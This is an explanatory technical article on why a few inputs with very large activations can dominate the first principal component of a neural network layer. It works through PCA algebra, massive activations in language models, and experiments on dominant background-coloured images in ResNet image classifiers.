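# Dominance of a few examples in the first principal component of a neural network layer's activations

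## What does it mean for a few examples to dominate the first principal component?

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations for that input. The list can contain thousands of numbers, so researchers often look for the few directions in which the lists vary most across inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique, finds these directions and ranks them by how much variation lies along each. The top-ranked direction is the first principal component, or PC1. In some networks, a small share of the inputs, those with very large activations, almost entirely determines PC1's direction, so PC1 can be a poor summary of the inputs as a whole.

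Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared image classifiers of different sizes. In the larger networks, they found long runs of layers in which PC1 accounted for most of the variation and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this to a small group of images, which shared a blue background in one network and a white one in another that differed only in its training run. Dominance by so few images complicates interpreting networks by their principal directions, which people have done for a long time. Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.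 Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, used PCA and related techniques to look for the visual attributes, such as the angle of an edge, behind the variation in an image network's early layers. These interpretations assume that the leading direction describes how inputs in general differ, but if a handful of inputs determine it, it may describe only how that handful differs from the rest.

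### The activation matrix and its rows

When $n$ inputs are run through a network, the outputs of one layer form an activation matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per input, and $p$ columns, one per neuron (here, a neuron is one of the layer's output numbers). Each row is a point in $p$-dimensional space. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this layout to compare two layers. The same examples go through both, so the rows of the two matrices match, though the columns may differ in number and meaning. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the columns, treating a neuron as the vector of its responses to a whole dataset.

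Researchers partly choose what each row represents. In an image classifier, the natural example is an image, but a convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of a grid laid over the image and outputs one number per position and filter. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to arrange these numbers. If there are 10,000 images, an 8 by 8 grid, and 64 filters, flattening each image's numbers into one row gives 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Treating each position as a separate observation gives 640,000 rows and 64 columns. Dey and colleagues ran a million images through their network and kept the activations at one random position in each, so each row was one position in one image. In the work on dominant images, each row is a whole image.

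In a language model, an example is usually a token position, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A text of 100 tokens supplies 100 rows, and a word that occurs twice supplies two. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, computed PC1 for a middle layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 50,000 token positions in Wikipedia articles, each with 768 activations. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and handles them much as a language model handles tokens, so its rows are patches. In an image classifier, "a few examples" means a few unusual pictures, but in a language model it may mean the same position in every text rather than a few unusual texts.

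Rows can also be averages. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies the characters that chatbots can take on. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the researchers used many responses to derive one vector for each of 275 character types, such as editor and ghost. The main axis of variation among those vectors lines up with the difference between the model's default Assistant character and the others. This axis describes how characters differ. PCA on the individual tokens of the same conversations would describe how tokens differ, and could well give another direction.

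### Six points, one of them far away

Take a layer with two neurons and six examples, A to F. Five of them lie close together and F lies far off.

| Example | Activations | Norm | Centred activations | Projection on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, −2) | −2 |
| B | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−2, −2) | −2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| D | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −3) | −3 |
| E | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, −2) | −2 |
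| F | (0, 12) | 12 | (0, 10) | 10 |

Centring means subtracting from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. The projection of an example onto a direction is its coordinate along that direction: if $x_i$ is the centred activation and $v$ a vector of length one, the projection is $x_i \cdot v$. The variance along $v$ is the sum of the squared projections divided by $n-1$, and PC1 is the $v$ that makes this variance as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the solution is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances of the columns), and that its eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ equals the variance along it. Dividing by the total variance gives the PC1 share,

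$$\text{PC1 share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_p}.$$

Before F is added, the other five examples average to (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. Their variance is 2 along the first neuron and 0.5 along the second, with no covariance. PC1 is therefore the direction (1, 0), which captures how A differs from B and accounts for 80% of the variance (2/2.5).

Adding F back moves the mean up to (0, 2). The variance is now 1.6 along the first neuron and 24.4 along the second, so PC1 is (0, 1), at right angles to its previous direction, and accounts for 24.4/26, or about 94%, of the variance. PC1 used to capture only the difference between A and B, but it no longer separates them, since both project to −2. All five ordinary points have negative projections because F has pulled the mean towards itself. F doesn't have to be on the vertical axis to have this effect. If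 it were at (12, 12), PC1 would point about 44.3° above the horizontal, almost straight at F, and account for 98% of the variance.

F is a dominant example in this small table. Its squared projection is 100, out of a total of 122 for all six examples, so it supplies 82% of the variance along PC1, and removing it rotates PC1 by 90 degrees. Real cases can be more lopsided. Nguyen and colleagues, who use the term "dominant datapoint", plotted the projections of test images in their large classifiers and found a bimodal distribution, with most images having small projections and some having projections orders of magnitude above the median. F's projection is only five times the median, ignoring signs. There is no agreed threshold for dominance, which is always relative to the other examples in the matrix.

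### Share, dominance and norm

PC1 can account for a high share of the variance without a few examples dominating it. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, and PC1 takes 78.8% of the variance. It corresponds to overall size, with large teeth towards one end and small teeth towards the other. The share is high because the nine measurements rise and fall together across the collection, not because a few giant teeth determine the axis. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual projections, since the share combines them all into one number.

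In the middle layers of the language models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Google's Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. For the patches of the vision transformer DINOv2-base, they measured 96.2%. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, where two of the 768 principal directions hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. Shares this large can disrupt ordinary procedures. For example, the method of Raghu and colleagues begins by keeping enough directions to cover 99% of a layer's variance and dropping the rest, so in that layer of Qwen-2.5-7B it would keep only PC1.

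The activation norm is the length of an example's activation vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Computing it doesn't require the mean or a principal component, so it is easy to compute, but it is also easy to confuse with the projection. F has both a large norm and a large projection (12 and 10), but a large norm does not guarantee a large projection. If every example in a layer had the same large activation vector, all the norms would be large, but centring would subtract that vector from every row and leave no variance. A large norm produces a large projection only if the example is far from the mean *and* lies roughly in the direction of PC1.

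Some researchers remove differences in norm before computing the principal components. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scales every row to length one, then centres the columns, and finds that 30 components cover between 40% and 90% of the variance in six language models. Scaling would move F to (0, 1), the same point as C, so F would have no more influence on PC1 than C does. A PC1 share from this procedure therefore describes a different matrix from one obtained with Delisle and Tan's, even for the same model, and it makes little sense to compare the two numbers.

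### Two vectors with one name

"First principal component" can refer to two vectors. One is the direction $v$, which has one entry per neuron and is (0, 1) in the example. The other is the list of projections $Xv$ (with $X$ centred), which has one entry per example and is (−2, −2, −1, −3, −2, 10). Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the name for the list and call the other usage confusing. Delisle and Tan use it for the direction. Nguyen and colleagues use it for the list, scaled to length one, in their formula for comparing layers. It is simplest to call the direction "PC1" and the list "the projections".

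Both vectors come out of one calculation, the singular value decomposition, which splits the centred matrix into a sum:

$$X = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Here $v_1$ is PC1, $s_1$ is the length of the list of projections, and $u_1$ is that list divided by $s_1$. For the six points, $s_1 = \sqrt{122} \approx 11.0$ and $u_1$ is roughly (−0.18, −0.18, −0.09, −0.27, −0.18, 0.91). One can also compute $u_1$ from $XX^\top$, the $n \times n$ table of dot products between examples.

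This is why two layers can share their projections without sharing a neuron space. Suppose a later layer has three neurons, the third of which outputs twice the value of the earlier layer's second neuron while the other two stay constant. Its PC1 is (0, 0, 1). The angle between this vector and the earlier layer's PC1, (0, 1), is undefined because the vectors have different dimensions. But the later layer's projections are double the earlier ones, so the two lists are identical once scaled to length one. Even if the layers had equal widths, comparing their directions would not be meaningful, because the fifth neuron of one layer generally doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron of the next. So when Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the first principal component persists through a run of layers, they were comparing lists of projections. They used the squared cosine between the lists,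 which correctly ignores sign, since replacing $v$ by $-v$ flips the sign of every projection but leaves the variance unchanged.

Residual connections are the main case in which directions are also comparable. A residual connection adds a block's input to the block's output, so that $y = F(x) + x$ in the notation of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), and the layers inside the block only have to compute the change $F(x)$. Coordinate $j$ of the output is therefore coordinate $j$ of the input plus whatever the block adds to it.

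In a transformer, this chain of additions runs from the first block to the last and forms the residual stream, so directions at blocks 5 and 20 are expressed in the same coordinate system. In a residual image network, the chain can break where the number of channels changes, because the shortcut may multiply $x$ by a matrix before adding it. Projections can agree even without a shared coordinate system, and Nguyen and colleagues saw similar runs of closely matching layers in networks without residual connections.

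## Why can a handful of large activations set the component's direction?

Variance adds up squared distances from the mean, so one example at distance 10 contributes as much as a hundred examples at distance 1. The first principal component (PC1) is the single direction with the most variance. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, ordinary examples spread their variance over hundreds of directions, while outliers that all lie in the same direction from the mean put nearly all of theirs into one. Outliers can therefore set PC1 without supplying most of the layer's variance, as long as there is more variance along their direction than along any other.

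### A model with two groups

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies at distance $M$ from the rest, in the direction of a unit vector $u$. Write each example as

$$x = m + bMu + z,$$

where $m$ is the centre of the ordinary examples, $b$ is 1 for a displaced example and 0 for an ordinary one, and $z$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ along each of $d$ directions. Because $b^2 = b$, the variance of $b$ is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$, or $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The noise is independent of $b$, so the covariance matrix is

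$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)M^2\,uu^\top.$$

The variance is $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)M^2$ along $u$ and $\sigma^2$ along every direction perpendicular to $u$. PC1 is therefore $u$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

For the PC1 share, it helps to measure the displacement against the typical length of a noise vector, which is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Let $r^2 = M^2/(d\sigma^2)$ and $x = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)r^2$ (a number from here on, not an example). Dividing the variance along $u$ by the total gives

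$$\text{PC1 share} = \frac{1/d + x}{1+x} \approx \frac{x}{1+x}$$

when $d$ is large.

| Displaced fraction $\varepsilon$ | $r$ | $x$ | PC1 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.0099 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 1% | 30 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 6 | 9 | 90% |

To account for half of the variance, a small group needs an $r$ of about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 10 for one example in a hundred and 32 for one in a thousand. But a much smaller $r$ is enough to set the component's direction. If the group is 1% of the examples and $r = 1$, it accounts for only about 1% of the variance, yet in a layer with 768 neurons the variance along $u$ is 8.6 times the variance along any other direction.

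Half the examples at $r = 2$ give the same 50% as 1% of them at $r = 10$, so the share alone can't tell two balanced classes from a few outliers. What differs is which examples supply the variance. Displaced examples lie $(1-\varepsilon)M$ from the overall mean and ordinary ones lie $\varepsilon M$ from it, so the displaced group supplies a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the variance between the groups. That is 99% of it when the group is 1% of the examples, and half of it when the groups are equal. (For the six points A to F, where $\varepsilon = 1/6$, the formula gives 83%, close to the 82% that F supplied.)

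The equal noise is the model's least realistic assumption. For the balanced case with $\sigma = 1$, *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) gives the same top eigenvalue as the formula above, one plus a quarter of the squared distance between the group means. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives a more general covariance, in which each group has its own noise matrix and a weighted average of the two replaces $\sigma^2 I$. PC1 then lines up with the difference between the groups only if the squared distance between them is large compared with the noise in its widest direction. Otherwise PC1 can miss the groups. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for two normal distributions that the components with the largest eigenvalues don't necessarily carry more of the distance between them. Ordinary activations in a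 real layer vary much more in some directions than in others, so the 1% at $r = 1$ would often fail to set PC1 there, while the 1% at $r = 30$ would usually still set it.

PC1 computed from $n$ examples is only an estimate of $u$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) analyzes this estimate with a spike model, whose covariance is $I + \beta uu^\top$. The model has a sharp transition in $\beta$, below which the data give no usable estimate of $u$. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the threshold for Gaussian data as $\beta = \sqrt{d/n}$. In the two-group model $\beta = dx$, so $x$ must exceed $1/\sqrt{dn}$. With 768 neurons and 50,000 examples, that is about 0.00016, far below the value of $x$ in every row of the table.

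A sample may also contain no dominant examples. Nguyen and colleagues compare layers on batches of 256 images. If 1% of images were dominant, about one such batch in 13 would have none.

### Where the two peaks come from

After centring, an example's projection on $u$ is $(b-\varepsilon)M$ plus the noise along $u$. Ordinary examples therefore gather around $-\varepsilon M$ and displaced ones around $(1-\varepsilon)M$. The noise vector is long, but its standard deviation along any one direction is only $\sigma$, so each group is narrow compared with the gap between them. If 1% of examples are displaced at $r = 10$ in 768 dimensions, $M$ is about $277\sigma$ and the groups are centred near $-2.8\sigma$ and $274\sigma$. Even the balanced groups at $r = 2$ are $55\sigma$ apart.

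In that 1% case, a displaced example's projection is about 99 times the size of an ordinary one's, which is consistent with the orders-of-magnitude gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between dominant images and the median. The same example looks much less extreme when measured in standard deviations. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* gives the centres of the displaced and ordinary groups in these units as $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ and $-\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, or 9.9 and −0.1 here. Increasing $M$ hardly changes these values, because moving the displaced examples farther away also increases the standard deviation.

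So far, every displaced example has had the same displacement. If the displacements vary, with mean $M$ and standard deviation $s$, the lower peak keeps its width, the upper one widens to $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and the variance along $u$ grows by $\varepsilon s^2$. When 1% of examples are displaced and $r = 10$, setting $s = M/2$ raises the PC1 share from 50% to 55%. If the displacements follow an exponential distribution, $s = M$ and the share rises to 67%. Exponential displacements are densest near zero, so a long tail replaces the upper peak. A bimodal distribution is therefore good evidence of a separate group, but a few examples can dominate PC1 even when the distribution isn't bimodal.

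### Outliers that point in different directions

The model also assumes a single direction $u$, and this assumption matters more than that of equal displacements. If the displaced 1% is split into $k$ equal parts, each displaced along its own direction and all the directions are orthogonal, the largest variance the outliers contribute along any one direction falls to $\varepsilon M^2/k$. At $r = 10$, the PC1 share drops from 50% to 25% with two directions and to 5% with ten, although the outliers' norms and total variance barely change. With three or more parts, several directions also tie for the largest variance, and noise determines which becomes PC1.

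The outliers have to lie along the same line, but they can point in opposite directions along it. If half of them lie at $+Mu$ and half at $-Mu$, the variance along $u$ is $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon M^2$, slightly more than if they were all at $+Mu$, and the projections onto $u$ have three peaks.

In networks where a few examples dominate, the large activations seem to share a direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that in their image classifiers, an example's activation norm correlates strongly with the size of its projection on PC1, and concluded that different dominant images produce activations that point in similar directions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compared the massive activations that inputs from several tasks produce in Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba language model, and found that their direction barely changes with the input.

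### How much can one example do?

Robust statistics, which studies how far a few observations can move an estimate, has a standard tool for this question. Take a distribution $F$ and an estimate $T(F)$, such as the top eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. Mix in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples that all sit at one point $a$. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate starts to move:

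$$\text{IF}(a) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_a\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the distribution with all its mass at $a$. For the detailed treatment in classical PCA, *Modal Principal Component Analysis* (2020) points to Frank Critchley's work of 1985 and to a 2005 paper by Croux and Ruiz-Gazen.

The formulas follow from the two-group calculation. With $\mu$ the mean of $F$, the mixture's covariance is

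$$(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top,$$

so at $\varepsilon = 0$ it changes at the rate $(a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top - \Sigma$. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal directions, $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ their eigenvalues, and $c_j = (a-\mu)\cdot v_j$ the coordinate of the new point along $v_j$. Standard first-order perturbation theory then gives

$$\text{IF}_{\lambda_1}(a) = c_1^2 - \lambda_1, \qquad \text{IF}_{v_1}(a) = \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{c_1 c_j}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_j}\, v_j.$$

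Fayomi, Pantazis and colleagues (2022) derive these in an equivalent form in *Cauchy robust principal component analysis* and prove that neither has a bound. The numerators are products of two coordinates of $a$, so doubling the distance of $a$ from the mean always quadruples its pull on the direction $v_1$. If $\lambda_2$ is close to $\lambda_1$, the denominator is small, and even a modest outlier rotates PC1 a long way.

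This sensitivity depends on how the covariance matrix is estimated. *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis* (2023) compares the classical covariance matrix with several estimators that give distant points less weight, and a point's influence on the eigenvectors is unbounded only for the classical one.

However, the influence function does not capture F's effect. F lies at right angles to the PC1 of the other five points, so $c_1 = 0$ and the formula gives F zero influence on the direction, yet adding F turned PC1 by 90 degrees. The formula misses this because it describes an infinitesimal amount of contamination, while F is one example in six.

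If F is at $(0, h)$ and $h$ increases from zero, the sum of squared deviations stays at 8 along the first neuron and is $2 + \tfrac{5}{6}h^2$ along the second. PC1 doesn't change until $h$ reaches about 2.68. Above that, the second neuron has the larger variance and PC1 is (0, 1).

Masioti, Li-Wai-Suen and colleagues (2022), in *A note on switching eigenvalues under small perturbations*, study such exchanges of rank, which Critchley had mentioned briefly. Their example has seven fatty-acid measurements on 96 commercial oils. After they remove one oil, the second and third eigenvalues are 9.850 and 9.545. But following each component through the removal gives about 9.60 for the old second and 9.82 for the old third, so the two have changed places, which a sorted list of eigenvalues does not show.

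The same algebra gives a rule for finite samples. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples at distance $h$ from the mean of the others, along $v_2$, replaces PC1 once

$$\varepsilon h^2 > \lambda_1 - \lambda_2,$$

where the eigenvalues describe the other examples. For a single example among $n$, the required distance is $\sqrt{n(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}$. That is a long way if $n$ is large, but it is finite for every $n$, so no amount of ordinary data makes PC1 safe from one sufficiently large activation. In the oil data, where $\lambda_1$ is about 453, a single new oil would have to lie roughly 206 units away to displace PC1, nearly ten times the standard deviation along it. Few measurements of real oils would do that. Language models, on the other hand, produce norm ratios of a thousand or more.

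### A lower bound for language models

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves a bound that needs no assumption about noise. The matrix $X$ contains a layer's uncentred activations for one text of $T$ tokens. Its row $x_0$ is the activation of the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token.

Two letters change meaning here. $M$ is now a squared norm, $M = \|x_0\|^2$, whereas in the two-group model it was a length. And $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $X$, which has nothing to do with the noise level $\sigma$. Let $R = \sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2$ be the sum of the other rows' squared norms, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The alignment term

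$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

lies between 0 (every other row is at right angles to $x_0$) and 1 (every other row is on the same line). Their Theorem 1 is

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length one, so any such $v$ gives a lower bound. For $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$, the entries of $Xv$ are the dot products $x_i\cdot v$, which equal $\|x_0\|$ for the BOS row and $\|x_i\|\cos\theta_i$ for the others. Their squares add up to $M + \alpha R$, which proves the theorem.

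The squared singular values of $X$ sum to $M + R$. Dividing by this sum, and writing $c = M/R$, gives the corollary on the top direction's share:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens whose BOS row is 100 times as long as each of the others, $c$ is about 10, and the top direction holds at least 91% of the total even if $\alpha = 0$. If the BOS row is 1,000 times as long, the top direction holds at least 99.9%. This bound is another form of the two-group result. If the ordinary rows are pure noise around the origin, $c$ is almost exactly $x$ and $\alpha$ is about $1/d$, so the bound becomes $(x + 1/d)/(x+1)$.

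Only the ratio of the largest norms to the others matters. Gemma 7B, a Google model, reaches a high ratio in an unusual way. All its token norms start out large, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS token's norm then stays large while the others shrink.

In Pythia 410M, a small open language model, the bound is loose in the early layers compared with measured values averaged over 100 texts. From about layer 5 to layer 15, where the BOS activation is massive, $\sigma_1^2$ nearly equals both $\|x_0\|^2$ and the total, so the bound is close to the measured value.

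They list as a limitation that the theorem singles out one massive row, while real models may have several. The others then count towards $R$ and reduce $c$, but if they lie on the same line as $x_0$, they also push $\alpha$ towards 1 and the bound stays high. The bound drops only when the massive rows point in different directions, and then the true share drops too. For two equal rows at right angles that are much larger than all the others, the bound and the true share are both about one half.

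### What centring changes

The theorem describes squared length, and the PC1 share describes variance. Delisle and Tan, whose PC1 shares are for centred activations, note this difference. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, relate the two through the identity

$$X_c^\top X_c = X^\top X - n\,\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean row and $X_c$ the centred matrix. Centring removes a single direction's worth of squared length, $n\|\bar{x}\|^2$ in all. The eigenvalues of the two matrices also interlace, as Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, shows for the corresponding tables of dot products. The largest centred eigenvalue therefore lies between the first and second uncentred ones.

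How much this matters depends on where the mean comes from. If the ordinary examples are centred on the origin and only the outliers pull the mean away, $\bar{x}$ points along $u$. Centring then multiplies the outliers' contribution to the variance by $1-\varepsilon$, a loss of 1% when they are 1% of the examples. Kim and You prove that whenever PC1 is parallel to the mean, as it is here, skipping centring doesn't change the principal directions.

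A large mean can also come from an offset that every example shares, and then the uncentred share is misleading. If we drop F and add 100 to the second coordinate of each of the points A to E, the top uncentred direction is (0, 1) and holds 99.98% of the squared length. Centring removes the shift, so PC1 and its 80% share are the same as before the shift. The theorem still holds for the shifted points, but its bound is high because they all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin ($\alpha$ is almost 1), which is unrelated to how they differ from one another.

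The theorem holds for any matrix, so it also applies to $X_c$, with $M$, $R$ and $\alpha$ recomputed from the centred rows. It then bounds the PC1 share itself. The centred version of $x_0$ is $(1-1/n)$ times its difference from the mean of the other rows, so its distance from that mean replaces its norm in the bound. For all six points, with F as $x_0$, the bound is 146/154, or 95%, before centring and 122/130, or 94%, after. Both bounds equal the actual share because F lies along the top direction in each case.

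## Which images dominate in convolutional networks, and what shows that they are the cause?

Algebra shows that a few large activations can determine PC1, but experiments are needed to tell whether they do so in a trained image classifier and which images produce them. Nearly all the direct evidence is in the 2022 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which tried to explain a puzzle in their earlier results. PC1's large share of the variance in big networks suggested that it captured something important about the data, yet projections onto PC1 were very different in two networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. The dominant images resolved the puzzle because they could differ from one network to the next.

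### The networks and the images

The networks were ResNets, image classifiers that use the residual connections described earlier. Nguyen and colleagues trained them on three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 10 classes (such as plane and truck) in the first and 100 in the second. Patch Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue, which the researchers cropped to the same size.

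They tested deep networks with 32 to 164 layers and wide networks with 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the usual number of channels. On CIFAR-100 the effect appeared only at greater depth, so they added networks of 218 and 224 layers. On Patch Camelyon, the effect appeared with 80 layers. For the comparisons between layers, they trained each architecture with ten seeds and ran the full test set through it. The more detailed experiments below cover fewer runs, sometimes only two or three.

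The projections come from test images, which the networks had not seen in training. Dominance must therefore be a response to some property that new images can also have, rather than a result of the network memorising particular images.

### What the dominant images have in common

In the large networks, whose projections had two peaks, the images with the largest projections clearly resembled one another. The blue and white backgrounds mentioned earlier come from two ResNet-164s (164 layers deep) trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The shade of blue varied from image to image. In one Patch Camelyon network, the dominant images had large dark spots, and in another they had clear pink backgrounds.

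These images also had much larger activation norms than the median image in the same batch. Within a single layer, dominant images resembled one another in cosine similarity, which ignores length, and so did ordinary images, but a dominant image did not resemble an ordinary one. Dominant images were far in distance even from each other, because their norms differed. They therefore share a direction but differ in displacement, which corresponds to the two-group model with a wide upper peak.

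Smaller networks did not show this pattern. Their projections formed a single peak, PC1 explained only a small fraction of the variance, and the images with the largest projections changed from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, this was true of both a 44-layer network of ordinary width and a 38-layer network of double width. What counts as small depends on the amount of training data. Networks too small to show the pattern when trained on all of CIFAR-10 did show it when trained on fewer images.

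The size of the dominant group also varies between networks. In one random batch of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues counted 14 dominant images (11%) for a wide network (38 layers, ten times the usual width) and only 2 (about 2%) for a ResNet-164. One batch gives only a rough estimate, with standard 95% intervals of about 7% to 17% for the wide network and 0.4% to 5.5% for the ResNet-164. A smaller group needs more extreme activations to account for the same share of the variance. In the two-group model, a group of 11% accounts for half of the variance once its displacement is 3.2 times the typical length of the noise, whereas a group of 2 in 128 needs a displacement of about 8 times that length.

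### Taking the images out

To test whether these images set PC1, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the test images by their projections at one layer of a ResNet-164, removed the top-ranked ones, and recomputed each layer's PC1 share from the rest. Removing the top 10% lowered the share substantially in all three training runs they examined, and removing the top 1% was enough in one of them.

Some of this drop would occur even without a separate group, because removing the examples with the largest projections always takes variance away from PC1. The size of the drop therefore matters. The table gives the expected PC1 share after each removal in four simple cases, all starting at 80%. The first case assumes a bell curve along PC1, and the others use the two-group model with many neurons.

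| Distribution along PC1 | All examples | Without the top 1% | Without the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 80% | 79% | 71% |
| Two equal groups | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% of examples displaced | 80% | 77% | near 0 |
| 1% of examples displaced | 80% | near 0 | near 0 |

(In a real layer the share wouldn't fall to nearly zero, because ordinary images also vary more in some directions than in others.)

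The three runs look like the last two rows. A collapse after removing 1% of the images is especially hard to explain without a small, distant group, because trimming 1% from a bell curve changes little. Removing images at random would not cause the collapse either, because the proportion of dominant images would stay about the same.

The wide network had 14 dominant images in 128, so removing 10% of the images might leave a few dominant ones behind. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried removing 20% as well. They measured the similarity between layers rather than the PC1 share, and it differed only modestly between the two removals.

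The removal test is convincing evidence that the dominant images cause PC1, in the sense that most of the variance comes from them, as it did from point F in the six-point example. Removing them does not change the network's weights or the activations of the remaining images. The test also does not show what about these images makes their activations large.

### Filling the whole image with one colour

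The background colour is the obvious candidate for the cause, but images with blue backgrounds may share other features. To isolate the colour, Nguyen and colleagues took the top left pixel of a dominant image, which usually belongs to the background, and copied it over the whole image. The resulting image has no object, edges or texture.

These solid images produced larger activations than the photographs they came from. The ResNet-164 whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, while the one whose dominant images had white backgrounds did the opposite. Solid green did not strongly activate either network. In a Patch Camelyon network, a solid image matching the pink background of a dominant image produced larger activations than the original in the later layers, where PC1 dominated.

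The green image is a control for the possibility that a network responds strangely to any picture of a single colour, since such pictures are unlike anything in the training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because green did not work, and white did not work in the "blue" network.

A solid image may exceed the original because its color covers more area. An image's row covers every position of the grid, so its squared norm is a sum over positions. If a filter responds to blue wherever it occurs, and blue covers half of a photograph, then extending the blue to the whole picture doubles that filter's contribution to the squared norm and makes the norm about 1.4 times as large. This would also explain why backgrounds matter so much, since few other simple properties cover most of an image.

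That is an inference, though, and the solid images don't test it. They also don't show that the background alone makes an ordinary photograph dominant. A more direct experiment would change only the background of a photograph, from green to blue, and check whether the photograph's projection moves from the lower peak to the upper one.

### Making colour unreliable during training

The two tests above examine trained networks. In a third test, Nguyen and colleagues changed the training itself. Their standard procedure flipped the images at random and shifted them by up to four pixels. Neither change affects colour, so a blue background stayed blue throughout training. In the new version, they also randomly dropped colour channels and varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

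This weakened the effect in large networks but did not always remove it. The reported measure is how much the long runs of near-identical layers shrank. In these networks, such runs occur only when there is a dominant PC1.

The colour augmentation test is the weakest of the three as evidence about colour specifically. Using smaller training batches or starting from a network already trained on other data also reduced the effect, and neither change has any particular connection to colour. The effect therefore seems fairly easy to disturb, and colour augmentation might work partly for the same reasons as those changes. Still, colour augmentation should reduce the effect if a reliable background colour is responsible, and together with the results from solid images, this makes a good case that it is.

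### Does the network use the background to classify?

The removal test identifies the images that set PC1, and the solid images identify a property that strongly activates the layers, but neither shows whether these large activations affect the network's output. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, point out that a displacement of any size in a layer's input has no effect on that layer if it is at right angles to the layer's weight vectors. A blue background could in principle move an image very far in one layer without affecting the predicted class.

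They also produced something like this in practice. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network further to keep its outputs the same while making all its layers look alike on the usual similarity score. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 85.5%. When they plotted the principal components of the last hidden layer, a noticeable set of images from a single class had moved away from all the others, although displacing images was not one of the training goals.

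A dominant component is evidently not necessary for good accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained some of their large networks with a penalty that applied whenever PC1's share in a layer exceeded 20%. ResNet-164 reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.4% without it, and a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100 improved from 74.1% to 75.1% with the penalty. They warn against reading too much into such gains, since a change in training can affect accuracy for other reasons.

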